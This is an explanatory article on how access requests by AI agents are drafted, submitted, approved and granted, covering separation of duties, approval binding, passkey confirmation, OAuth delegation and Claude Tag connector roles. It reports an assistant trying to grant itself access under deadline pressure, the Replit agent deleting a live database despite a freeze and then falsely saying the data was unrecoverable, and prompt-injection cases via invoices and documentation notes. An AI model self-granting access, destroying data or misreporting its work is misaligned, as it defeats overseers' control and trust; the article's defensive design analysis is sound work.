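# Human approval of AI agents' access to tools: who drafts, who submits and who grants

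## What is the difference between drafting an access request and granting it?

Companies restrict which employees and programs can use their databases. An employee or program that needs access has to request it, and someone responsible for the data decides whether to grant it. An AI assistant can find out which tool or data a job requires, choose a level of access and write the request. Whether it should also submit, approve or carry out the request depends on what each of those acts does.

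Suppose a finance team wants to check its invoices against the company's sales records at the end of a quarter. The team shares an agent, an AI system that chooses and uses tools over several steps to complete a task. The agent doesn't have access to the sales database, so an analyst asks it to work out how to get it. The agent searches the company's data catalogue, finds that it needs to read the orders and refunds tables, and writes a request for read access for its own account. The analyst reads the request and submits it under her name. The sales manager, who is responsible for the database, approves access for ninety days. A separate program then adds the permission, and the agent runs its first query that evening.

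### What each step changes

There are five steps in that story: draft, submit, approve, grant and use.

A draft is a proposed access request that has no effect until someone submits it. The analyst can delete it without affecting the sales database. Its contents still matter because they determine the request that everyone later looks at, including which tables it covers, who would get access and for how long. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general, treating the model's output as a proposal that informs the access decision but is never the decision itself.

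When the analyst submits the request, she creates a record, puts her name to the stated need, and places the request in the sales manager's queue for approval. The agent still cannot read any rows, because the sales manager has not yet granted access.

Approval is a recorded decision that this specific request may go ahead, made by an authorised person or, where policy allows, by software. It doesn't change any permissions either. If the program that carries out approvals is down over the weekend, the finance agent still has no access, even though its request was approved.

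The grant is the change that gives an identity a permission it did not have. In the example, a provisioning service makes the grant. This component has the power to make grants and acts only on recorded approvals. The agent can then read the two tables whether or not anyone is watching. If the sales manager had set no end date, the agent would have standing access, which lasts until someone removes it.

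Data moves at the use step, which is the hardest to undo. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that withdrawing access can block future reads but cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient. A sales manager who withdraws access on day ten can stop the next query but cannot get back the spreadsheet that went to the auditors on day nine.

### Tools, permissions, grants and approvals

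A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query or an email service. The model produces a structured call, and the host software runs it and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose its next step. A connector is a configured link between an agent and one outside service. It includes a credential, which is the key or token that the service accepts as proof of who is calling.

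People can easily mistake any of these for permission. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than just look things up. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a tool's availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it may do. The finance agent may have a working query tool and a connector to the finance ledger, but neither entitles it to use the sales database. Permissions can also be too broad. An ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify a recipient, so a valid credential can allow messages that nobody meant to allow.

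They define *authority* as the whole scope of what a person, agent or service may access and bring about. A *permission* is one unit of that authority, a specific operation or access. A *grant* is the part of a user's authority currently delegated to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. (When the question is who makes a grant, it is more useful to define it as the change that creates the permission.) An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

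Older writing on computer security did not always separate the decision to allow access from the change that provides it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that engineers still use, defines "grant" as "to authorize". The closest term to "approval" in its glossary is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access, which lets a person judge whether the need is real.

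### Approving access and approving an action

Zhou and Zhang's definition of approval covers both granting an agent access and allowing a single tool call, and people use "human in the loop" for both. When the sales manager approves the finance agent's access, he permits future use, which may include hundreds of queries, none of which he will see. When a user approves a single tool call, such as one query or one email, the agent usually has the permission already, and the user decides only whether the agent can use it this time.

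PegasusAI Studio is a good example of the approval of single actions. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe it as a web gateway where scientists build and run large computations on shared machines with the help of coding agents. They put an agent's freedom on a scale with three levels:

- At *assist*, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them.
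- At *approve*, the agent makes changes and runs commands itself, but has to ask before the riskier ones.
- At *autopilot*, it acts without asking.

The default is *approve*. The agent may read logs and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without a prompt. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the home directory, and before every launch of a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that an agent can carry out the action reliably without human correction. They have built a feedback card to collect such evidence, but had received no answers from it when they wrote.

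None of these levels gives the agent any privilege the user lacks, because every process it starts runs under the user's identity with the user's own token. In one case, a reconstruction of the first black-hole images failed twice because three of its four software containers were missing. The agent found the fault, rebuilt the containers with the user's approval and ran the computation again, and all 55 jobs finished. The user's approval allowed the repair but did not widen anyone's permissions.

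The two sorts of approval overlap when a tool edits permissions. Approving that call amounts to approving a grant, which the user may have no right to do. Thareja and colleagues guard against a small version of this problem by requiring the agent to ask before writing outside the project folders, partly because a write to its own configuration could change what it may do without asking. Surapani and colleagues put permission changes in the same high-risk class as payments and deletions, and want fresh approval from the owner for each.

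To decide whether a new step needs a new approval, Zhou and Zhang ask whether the agent is choosing within its grant or expanding it. Suppose the finance agent reads in the database's documentation that older refunds are in an archived part of the refunds table. It can act on that, because the sales manager has already approved access to the table. Suppose it also finds a note there with instructions to copy the payroll table. The note may be genuine and sensible, but its writer has only proposed wider access, and someone with the authority to grant that access must approve it.

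So an agent can carry out one approved decision through several tool calls without asking a person each time. Surapani and colleagues are more wary of approval in advance. They argue that when someone approves a broad tool or account before work begins, nobody yet knows which calls will follow, so they want a check at every call. These positions are closer than they sound, because software can do the checking. It can compare each query with a grant that covers two tables for ninety days, and send the agent back to a person only when a query falls outside that grant.

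### Five ways to divide the steps

The finance team's request could run through quite different arrangements. In all of them the access is for the team's shared agent.

| Design | Draft | Submit | Approve | Grant | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain only | Analyst, with the agent's guidance on the form | Analyst | Sales manager | Provisioning service | Finance agent |
| Draft only | Finance agent | Analyst | Sales manager | Provisioning service | Finance agent |
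| Draft and submit | Finance agent | Finance agent, in the analyst's name | Sales manager | Provisioning service | Finance agent |
| Approval by policy | Finance agent | Analyst or finance agent | Software that applies written rules | Provisioning service | Finance agent |
| Self-approval | Finance agent | Finance agent | Finance agent | Finance agent, or the provisioning service on the agent's word | Finance agent |

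Going from "explain only" to "draft only" gives up little control, at least on paper, because the analyst still has to vouch for the need herself. Under "draft and submit", nobody on the requesting side reads the request before it is sent, so the sales manager is its only human reader. Under "approval by policy", people exercise their judgment earlier, when they write the rules. "Self-approval" involves no human judgment and results in a self-grant, which is a grant that an agent brings about for itself or its user without independent approval.

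A company can believe it has "draft only" when it in fact has "self-approval". Saltzer and Schroeder explain why by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking the file's access list for O'Hara is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who may change it, and so on up. An agent that has no access to the sales database but can write to the table where the company stores approvals is in the same position.

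### The older rules behind the separation

Least privilege is the most familiar of these rules. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. For the finance team, the rule excludes a request for write access, or for the whole sales database when two tables are enough. It also excludes lending the agent the sales manager's login.

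With agents, the rule starts to apply earlier, when the request is drafted. Zhou and Zhang observe that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan the agent picks. The agent should first look for a plan that reaches the goal at an acceptable quality using only the permissions it already has. Only if it finds none should it propose a wider grant, accept a reduced result or ask for clarification.

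Suppose the sales team already publishes monthly totals in a folder that the finance agent can read, and those totals are enough for the check. The agent then doesn't need to request any access. If it goes straight to customer-level orders instead, it might request only the permissions its plan needs and still request far more than the job needs. The sales manager would have trouble spotting this, because the request is well argued and includes nothing the plan could do without.

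Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973, compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box and to a weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. In the finance case, the sales manager holds one key, the approval, and the provisioning service holds the other, the power to change permissions. The rule excludes any arrangement in which the agent can use both, so tricking the agent into drafting a bad request does not by itself change any permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks this one is not automatically unsafe, but someone should be able to explain why it is acceptable.

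Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. Clark and Wilson brought it from bookkeeping into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and yet another authorises payment. A clerk who could do all of this could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came, but he would need accomplices if different people handled the steps.

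The rule can apply to each transaction rather than to each job title. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Similarly, the finance team's manager may approve the sales team's requests to see the finance ledger. He may not approve a request he submitted for his own team's agent, even though a human would have done both the submitting and the approving. The agent and the analyst it drafts for are best counted as one party, since they are working toward the same result. Using a second agent as the approver is more doubtful. Its separate account formally satisfies the rule, but if it runs on the same model as the first agent and reads the same documents, one misleading document could lead both to the same mistake.

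The kind of failure called a confused deputy takes its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler, the program that translates users' code, permission to write in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file.

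Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to keep them apart. He says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. An approver can therefore make a safe agent unsafe by granting it access, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Tymshare first tried a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy proposed capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so the user would have to hand over a right to the billing file, not just its name.

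Hardy's story is a reason for the finance team not to give the drafting agent an administrator's credential, even with firm instructions to use it only for approved requests. Anyone who can talk to the agent, or put text where the agent will read it, could try to use the administrator's power through it. The attempt would fail if the agent didn't have the credential.

Barring an agent from granting access does not prevent misuse of the access it properly holds. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment or forward data. The agent hands the job to a second agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment or mail service then receives a valid credential and acts on it, with no way to detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email. Even if the sales manager's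 approval was sound, the finance agent could still send the refunds table to an outsider on day forty if it also has a tool for sending mail and mistakes a line in an invoice for an instruction.

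## How does a request become working access without the agent granting it?

An assistant built only to file access requests may still try to grant access itself. Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who has built several enterprise AI products, described such a case in November 2026 in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. While his team was testing an assistant that could file requests, a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried the permission endpoint, the address where an application accepts changes to who may see what, instead of filing a request. Nobody had told it to do this, and Vuppala attributes it to eagerness to help.

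This is one practitioner's account. Vuppala doesn't name the product or the model, or report how often the agent did this or whether the call went through. The design he drew from it is still worth examining closely because it assigns each step to a component that a company can inspect. Several other design documents from the same months describe similar approaches.

### From a question to a submitted request

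Vuppala explains the design through an invented employee, Emily, who has a customer review the next day. She asks the company's assistant to get her view access to the Acme usage dashboard. The access is for Emily's own account, not for the agent.

The workflow takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session, so nothing that she or the agent types can change who is making the request. A stored link maps that identity to her account in the analytics application. The agent then looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what Emily is allowed to discover, and if two dashboards match, it asks her to choose. From then on, the workflow uses the dashboard's system identifier, which stays the same if somebody renames the dashboard.

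Next, a policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request viewing access, but it doesn't grant that access. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on adding approval to agent systems, lists four checks for any proposal: whether its fields make sense, whether the things it names exist, whether policy lets this actor request this effect, and whether a person accepted this exact effect. If Emily's request passed only the first three, the workflow would still have to hold it.

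The agent now shows Emily exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This arrangement lies between "draft only" and "draft and submit" because the agent files the request, but only after Emily has read it and agreed.

Emily's confirmation expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system compares the submission with the recorded confirmation, verifies which program is calling, accepts the request once and returns a tracking number. If the agent switches to another dashboard or asks for editing rights, Emily has to confirm again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly tells developers whose agents remember past approvals to tie each approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and never to issue one that covers all future operations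 of a type.

### Why the application has to refuse the call

While the request waits, Emily tells the agent that the owner is out and asks it to give her access directly. The agent tries the permission endpoint, as the test agent did. In Vuppala's design, the application identifies the caller as the assistant and rejects the change.

The application's access check compares the caller's identity with a list of who may change permissions. It doesn't depend on the conversation, so the result is the same whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to the call. If the team had instead told the agent never to grant access, that instruction would have been just one of several pieces of text influencing the model's output, along with Emily's deadline and every document the agent reads.

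UT Austin uses an incident from July 2025 to show the weakness of instructions. SaaStr, which runs events for software founders, was building an application on the coding platform Replit and had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. On the ninth day, the agent erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the live database. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential worked on both the live database and the development copy.

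The permission prompts that many coding agents show users don't close this gap, because they cover only tool calls in the agent's own software during an interactive session. When a company's own program calls an outside service overnight, there is no prompt and nobody to ask, so the company has to build the approval step itself.

The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

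An application can refuse the agent only if it can tell the agent apart from an administrator. Vuppala therefore warns against giving the agent a shared admin account to get a demonstration working. The shared account creates a confused deputy. It also makes the grant look legitimate, because an admin account made it, and the log shows a service account instead of Emily's request. If someone later asks why she can see the data, nobody can find out who approved it, or whether anyone did.

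In his design, the agent connects to an endpoint that can only check access. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing access, and the agent never sees that credential. Emily's sign-in shows who she is and her confirmation shows that she wanted the request filed, but neither gives the agent administrator rights.

After the refusal, the agent tells Emily that it can't grant access and that her request is awaiting approval. If the company's policy names a backup approver, the agent offers that option. UT Austin adds that the software must never treat an approver's absence as permission. An emergency route can exist, but it should have stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. The application also writes the refused call to a log that the agent can't edit and links it to Emily's request.

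### Binding the approval to one request

Suppose the dashboard's backup approver now opens the request. Approval binding is the check that what the provisioning service grants is exactly what the approver saw and approved. It needs a record that is precise enough to compare. Emily's might look like this:

```json
{
  "request_id": "REQ-20418",
  "requester": "employee-1177",
  "drafted_by": "access-assistant",
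  "account_to_receive_access": "analytics-user-5521",
  "resource": "dashboard-8830",
  "access_level": "view",
  "access_ends": "2026-12-18",
  "reason": "Acme customer review on 19 November"
}
```

An approval that read only "dashboard access for Emily" would leave someone else to fill in the level and the end date. With a full record, the workflow can compute a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the text. SHA-256, the method in UT Austin's slides, turns text of any length into a 64-character string. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. The workflow first has to put the record into a fixed form, because reordering the fields or adding a space would also change the digest.

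When the approver agrees, the workflow stores the digest in a separate approval record:

```json
{
  "request_sha256": "4be1...",
  "approver": "employee-0932",
  "issued_at": "2026-11-18T15:10:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-11-18T15:25:00Z",
  "nonce": "c07d..."
}
```

The nonce is a random value that the system accepts only once. Just before the grant, the provisioning service recomputes the digest of the request record. If a software fault had since changed "view" to "edit", the new digest might begin with "a93f" instead of "4be1", and the service would stop. The digest doesn't show which field changed, but comparing the current record with a saved copy would.

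The fifteen minutes, which UT Austin also uses as its example, start when the approver decides, so Emily's request can wait in the queue for days. They don't affect how long her access lasts. The approval above lapses at 15:25 if the service hasn't used it, while the access it allows would last until 18 December.

A valid grant has to meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | When Emily's request would fail |
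|---|---|
| The account is the one in the approved record | The grant names a colleague's account |
| The resource is the same | The grant names a dashboard that covers every customer |
| The access level is the same | "View" has become "edit" |
| The approver is not the requester | Emily is herself the backup approver and approves her own request |
| The approver still has authority over the resource | The approver handed the dashboard to another team an hour ago |
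| The approval has not expired | The provisioning service was down and restarts at 16:00 |
| Nobody has used the approval before | The service already made this grant, and an administrator has since removed it |

A matching digest confirms that the account, resource and access level are the ones that were approved. It can't show whether the approver has since changed jobs, so the service has to check the approver's authority when it grants access. Vuppala wants the service to recheck Emily too, and to pause the workflow for review if she has moved off the Acme account since she made the request. The general rule in UT Austin's slides is to recheck the conditions at the last responsible moment and, if any have changed, to prepare a new request instead of relying on the old approval.

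*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise a transaction, requires the approver to have independent authority over that transaction. If a senior director with no authority over the Acme dashboard approved Emily's request, the service should not grant access, even with perfect proof of the director's identity. When an agent proposes the transaction, the approval covers only that transaction and does not change the agent's standing limits.

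Exact matching also blocks harmless changes. If the approver wants Emily to have access for a week instead of a month, the earlier end date produces a new digest, even though it reduces her access. The workflow then has to create a new record and send it to the approver for approval. This takes a little time, but the provisioning service never has to determine which changes are harmless.

People also can't read digests. *Provable Authority* describes the approver as approving a digest and not a screen, but the approver decides by looking at a screen. Emily's record contains "dashboard-8830", and the approver will probably see "Acme usage dashboard". If the agent supplied that label, the approver could agree to one thing while the digest covered another. The workflow should therefore generate the display from the record and look up the dashboard's name in the application.

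Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation of an open-source agent project, also includes the explanation in the digest. Its record contains the action, the agent's stated reason, the estimated impact and how to undo the action. An investigator can then prove both what the approver was told and what they approved. This seems the better choice for access requests, because a false reason could lead someone to approve a request whose technical fields were all correct.

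### Proof that a person confirmed

A digest shows what was approved, but the company also has to know that a person approved it. Vuppala points out that the record means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself. He thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but that seems right only if the agent can't act inside the session. If the assistant operates Emily's browser, it is signed in as Emily, and the server receives the same session details whichever of them clicks the button.

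For riskier requests, Vuppala wants something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is present. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the person's phone, computer or security key, and the device uses it only after a touch, a PIN, or a face or fingerprint check. The company holds the matching public key. To confirm a request, the server sends a value called a challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

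In an ordinary sign-in the challenge is random, so the signature shows only that the holder was there at that moment. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for authenticating AI agents, uses the digest of a document as the challenge instead. The person's signature then applies only to that document, and existing passkey devices can produce it without changes. A company could use the same method for access requests by having the approver's passkey sign the digest of Emily's record.

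*Agent Authenticator* uses signed documents called mandates, which state what an agent's credential may do. A mandate lists the agent's key, the services that may accept it, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh human approval, and an expiry date. When the agent later acts, its signed message contains two separate flags. The "mb" flag means that the agent is within its mandate, and the "ha" flag means that a human approved this specific action. A message with "ha" set must also include the person's passkey signature over the message's digest, so a service can check the approval without trusting the agent.

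The method of confirmation matters more than where it happens. *Provable Authority* accepts that a browser can provide high assurance, while a process that relies only on text messages ordinarily can't. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification for records of human authorisation, notes that existing standards can attest that a computer or program is trustworthy, but that this doesn't show that a named human authorised an action.

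Some companies already sell this sort of confirmation. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway from Hypr that keeps the credentials for a company's tools and gives agents short-lived tokens, each for one tool. For sensitive operations, it asks a human supervisor to approve with a passkey. Proof, an identity company, has the user review the requested action and authorise it biometrically. A hardware-protected key then signs evidence linking the user's verified identity to the approved terms, and the receiving service can check that evidence independently. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and even if the products work as described, a valid signature shows only that someone unlocked the right device. That person may not have read the request carefully.

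### From approval to an open dashboard

After the approver signs off, the provisioning service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record, not from the agent. The grant therefore stays the same even if the agent misunderstands the decision or tells Emily that she now has editing rights. After the checks on Emily and the approver, the service sends the application a request to add viewing access, and the application checks that the service is allowed to make that change.

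The provisioning service is still a powerful account, and a fault in it could affect many people. Its narrow job is an advantage because it doesn't have to interpret Emily's messages or the documents the agent reads, so persuasive text in them can't make it issue a different grant. Most of the protection then depends on preventing the agent from writing approvals into the workflow record, since it would in effect be granting itself access.

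Even after a successful grant adds Emily's permission in the application, a missing licence or an account restriction may still stop her from opening the dashboard. Vuppala's agent therefore checks her effective permissions, meaning what the application will let her account do on that dashboard. A test from a service account wouldn't confirm her access, because that account may have access when Emily's doesn't.

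If Emily can view the dashboard, the agent sends her the link. If something still blocks her, the agent tells her the approval came through but viewing doesn't work yet. If it can't check, it tells her that her access is unverified. In the last two cases, it also reports the problem to the access team with the request number, so the team can look up the requester, the approver, the service that tried to make the change and the application's response.

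In its slides, UT Austin recommends a receipt for each effect, listing the approval, the conditions that the software rechecked and the result it observed. It insists on comparing the receipt with the actual system because an agent's own report is not evidence. After the Replit agent erased SaaStr's records, it falsely claimed that nobody could restore them.

### What the two OAuth standards record

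Vuppala suggests building on two existing standards. Both extend OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program use another on someone's behalf. The first program gets a token from a component called an authorization server and presents it to the second.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define OAuth Token Exchange, a way to trade existing tokens for a new one. The assistant can send one token that represents Emily and another that represents itself. The new token can then identify both:

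```json
{
  "sub": "employee-1177",
  "act": { "sub": "access-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://requests.example.com",
  "scope": "submit_access_request"
}
```

Here "sub" identifies Emily, for whom the assistant makes the call, and "act" identifies the assistant. The "aud" field names the request system, where the token is meant to be used, and "scope" limits what the assistant can do there. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Emily and the receiving system can't tell the assistant from her. Vuppala's design needs delegation because an application can't refuse the assistant if the token shows only Emily. The standard permits both, and the authorization server's policy determines which one a company gets.

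A token can also carry a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for Emily. If the assistant hands work to another agent, the new token can list the earlier actors inside the current actor's entry. Those earlier names are only a history, so the receiving system must base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor.

The exchange doesn't link the old and new tokens, so if the company cancels Emily's original token, the assistant's new one may keep working unless the company has arranged otherwise. This is a good reason to make the new token short-lived. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, also notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to classify actors. As a result, not every application can reliably tell from "access-assistant" in the "act" field that the caller is an AI agent. The draft proposes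 a common format.

The other standard makes the request more specific. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define Rich Authorization Requests because a simple scope such as "read profile" can't express something like a payment of 45 euros to one merchant. A program can instead send a structured description. The assistant's might be:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "access_request",
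      "actions": ["submit"],
      "identifier": "dashboard-8830",
      "privileges": ["view"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Only the "type" field is required, and it determines which other fields may appear. The authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognize or a field that the type doesn't allow. The server and the application that receives the token share responsibility for enforcing what the user agreed to.

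An object in this structure covers every combination of the values it lists, which can be more than a quick reading suggests. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" in one object. If the user agrees, the program may read and write both. A program that needs only to read the contacts and write the photos has to send two separate objects. An approval screen should therefore spell out the combinations.

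RFC 9396 also allows the final permission to differ from the requested one. A program might ask for account information without naming any accounts, and the authorization server would add the ones the user picks. A workflow that binds approval to a digest of the request should compute the digest after such additions. Otherwise the digest would cover a request whose most important field, the list of accounts, is still empty.

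The standard has no general way to decide whether one request covers more access than another. "Write" may include "read" in one application but not in another, so each application's designers have to supply the rules for comparing requests. Approval binding avoids the problem by accepting only an exact match. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that a request can change as it passes through the user's browser. Where that matters, the program must protect the request, for example by signing it or sending it directly to the authorization server.

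Neither standard specifies whether Emily should see the dashboard, what she may delegate to the assistant, or who has to approve her request. Jones and colleagues leave the trust model to each deployment. A token can show that the assistant is acting for Emily and wants to submit a request for one dashboard, but someone still has to write the policy, and the receiving system has to enforce it. In guidance on its own agent identities, Microsoft similarly says that OAuth permissions determine whether an agent can call an application, but not whether it should carry out the action under a company's policies and approval thresholds.

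### Three tests before release

Vuppala would run Emily's request in three ways before releasing the assistant. Each run begins with the same successful sign-in.

In the normal run, the designated approver approves the request and the tester confirms that Emily's own account can open the dashboard. This check would reveal a wrong link between her company identity and her analytics account, a provisioning service that lacks the permission it needs, or a missing licence, all of which the tester would miss by checking only that the request was approved.

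For the refusal run, the tester gives the agent the same verified user and the same urgency, and lets it try to grant access directly. The application should refuse, and Emily's permissions should not change. If the call succeeds, the agent is probably using an administrator's credential, or the application is accepting Emily's valid sign-in as permission to change access. The call must reach the application for the test to be valid, because a model's refusal to try shows only how the model behaved that day.

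The timeout run covers a more ordinary fault, in which the request system saves Emily's request but the connection fails before the tracking number reaches the agent. The agent then submits the same confirmed request again. The tester should find exactly one request, and the retry should return the original tracking number. Two requests would mean that the system had accepted two submissions on one confirmation. An approver might then reject one copy while a colleague approved the other.

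None of the three runs changes the record between approval and grant or presents an expired approval, so a system could pass them all with its approval binding switched off. A company that relies on binding should add a run that changes the access level after the approver has signed, and check that the provisioning service does not grant access.

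## Who may submit and approve requests in current products?

Vuppala's team built its own workflow, so it could choose which component would submit requests, approve them and grant access. A company that buys an agent gets the vendor's choices. Some products require a person to start every request, while others give an agent tools for approving requests or changing permissions directly.

### Adding a connector to Claude Tag

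Claude Tag puts Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. Anyone in a channel can give Claude a task by typing "@Claude", and everyone there can read the result. The product is in public beta, so its rules may still change. Claude has its own accounts in the company's other systems, and each connector holds the credential for one of those accounts.

Anthropic reserves the power to add connectors for Owners of the company's Claude organisation and the people they delegate it to. On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic offers two ways to delegate, one for the whole company and one for single channels:

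| Role | Power over Claude's connectors |
|---|---|
| Owner | Adds them for the whole company, a workspace or a channel |
| Claude Tag admin | Much the same, once an Owner has assigned the permission |
| Channel manager | Adds and deletes credentials for assigned channels |
| Built-in Admin | No more than an ordinary member |
| Channel member | Sees which connectors the channel has |

Despite its name, the built-in Admin role doesn't include the Claude Tag permission. Channel managers can delete some credentials they aren't allowed to add, including ones an Owner added. Claude then loses access to that service until an Owner or a Claude Tag admin restores the credential. A mistaken deletion is inconvenient, but it can only reduce Claude's access.

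An Owner often doesn't have the key to the system she wants to connect. Suppose the finance team uses Claude Tag as its shared agent, and the sales database has a web API. The database's administrator can create accounts in the database but has no admin role in Claude. The Owner opens the connector form and copies a setup link for him. He follows it, signs in to the company's Claude organisation and submits the key. The key stays inactive until the Owner reviews it and clicks "Approve".

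In this process the approver goes first, and the person who submits supplies a key rather than stating a need. The link lets them avoid sending the key through chat or email. It doesn't require a second person to review every connector, because an Owner who already has the key can paste it into the form and activate it herself. The database's administrator provides the real second check, outside Claude, by deciding what the new account may read. Anthropic recommends a dedicated account for each service and read-only access for data warehouses, since Claude can't do more than the key allows.

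Setup links can't restrict a key to particular paths, the parts of a web interface that a key may call. An Owner who wants this restriction has to add it after she approves the key, and the change takes up to about a minute to apply. Until then, the key may have wider access than she intended.

### How the proxy keeps the key from the model

Claude does its channel work in a sandbox, an isolated computer that Anthropic creates for each thread. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the keys stay in a separate store. When Claude's code calls the sales database, the call leaves the sandbox without a key and goes to Agent Proxy. If an admin has listed the destination for one of the keys, the proxy fetches that key, attaches it and forwards the call. An admin can also allow calls to some websites without a key. The proxy blocks all other calls.

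Claude therefore couldn't reveal any credentials if a document tricked it into trying, because it has none. This works only if all keys stay out of the sandbox, and Anthropic warns admins not to store them in its environment variables, where every session can read them. The proxy also doesn't prevent misuse of access that Claude properly holds, since it attaches the key to any call that matches the admin's list, even if a misleading invoice prompted the call.

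Anthropic also refuses to save a connector that would send a credential to its own websites, including claude.ai, where admins manage Claude Tag. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but one effect is that nobody can use a connector to give Claude an admin's credential for Claude's own settings.

### Can Claude request a missing connector?

Anthropic documents no way for Claude to submit a request for a connector. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* says that if Claude tries to reach a website that no setting allows, it reports in the thread that the proxy blocked the call and names the website. An admin then has to add the website in the settings. Members can ask Claude what it can access from their channel, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* advises them to ask their admin for anything missing.

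This is close to the "explain only" design. A member could ask Claude to write the message to the admin, but it would be ordinary text with no fields for the account, access level or end date, so the admin would still fill in the form by hand.

Claude Tag has proposals and requests for things other than connectors. A member can ask Claude to add a plugin, a packaged set of instructions for using a tool or following a process. Claude proposes the change and makes it only after someone in the channel selects "Confirm". A member who hits a spending limit can send the admin a request for more usage from within Slack. Anthropic also mentions a "tool or permission request" that outside guests in a channel cannot approve, but doesn't explain what it covers. So the parts of a connector request exist in the product, but Anthropic hasn't described a way to use them to request a connector.

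In claude.ai, Claude's ordinary chat service, members who can't add a connector themselves can select "Request" on the connector's page. An Owner then approves the request, declines it, or declines it and blocks further requests. Anthropic turns this feature on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans. A person submits each request, and Claude Tag's channels don't share claude.ai connectors.

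Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes two planned features. Just-in-time grants would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. A separate check would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the permissions of the person asking allow it. Anthropic's administration pages from early December 2026 describe neither feature, so it is safer for a company to plan as if they haven't shipped.

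### What a Claude Tag approver is really granting

In the earlier example, the sales manager approved access for one agent. In Claude Tag, approving a connector also lets everyone in the channel use it through Claude. Anthropic warns that members can ask Claude to read code repositories and documents that their own accounts can't open, if the channel's settings allow Claude to read them.

The sales manager has to consider who is in the finance channel, who could join it later, and what Claude would tell them. If a temporary worker joins the channel in March, he can ask Claude about refunds that day. Nobody has to submit or approve a request for him, because the sales manager's approval in January in effect covered him.

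The default setting can give many more people access than an Owner intends. If an Owner adds the company's first credential for a service from the Connectors tab, which Anthropic has since renamed "Claude's connectors", it works in every workspace and channel as soon as she saves it. An Owner who meant to connect the sales database only for the finance team would also connect it for marketing and support. She can avoid this by starting from the finance channel's own page, or by putting the connector in a bundle, a named set of access that applies nowhere until she chooses the places. A second credential for the same service starts switched off everywhere, so an admin who has only added second credentials could easily expect the first to start switched off too.

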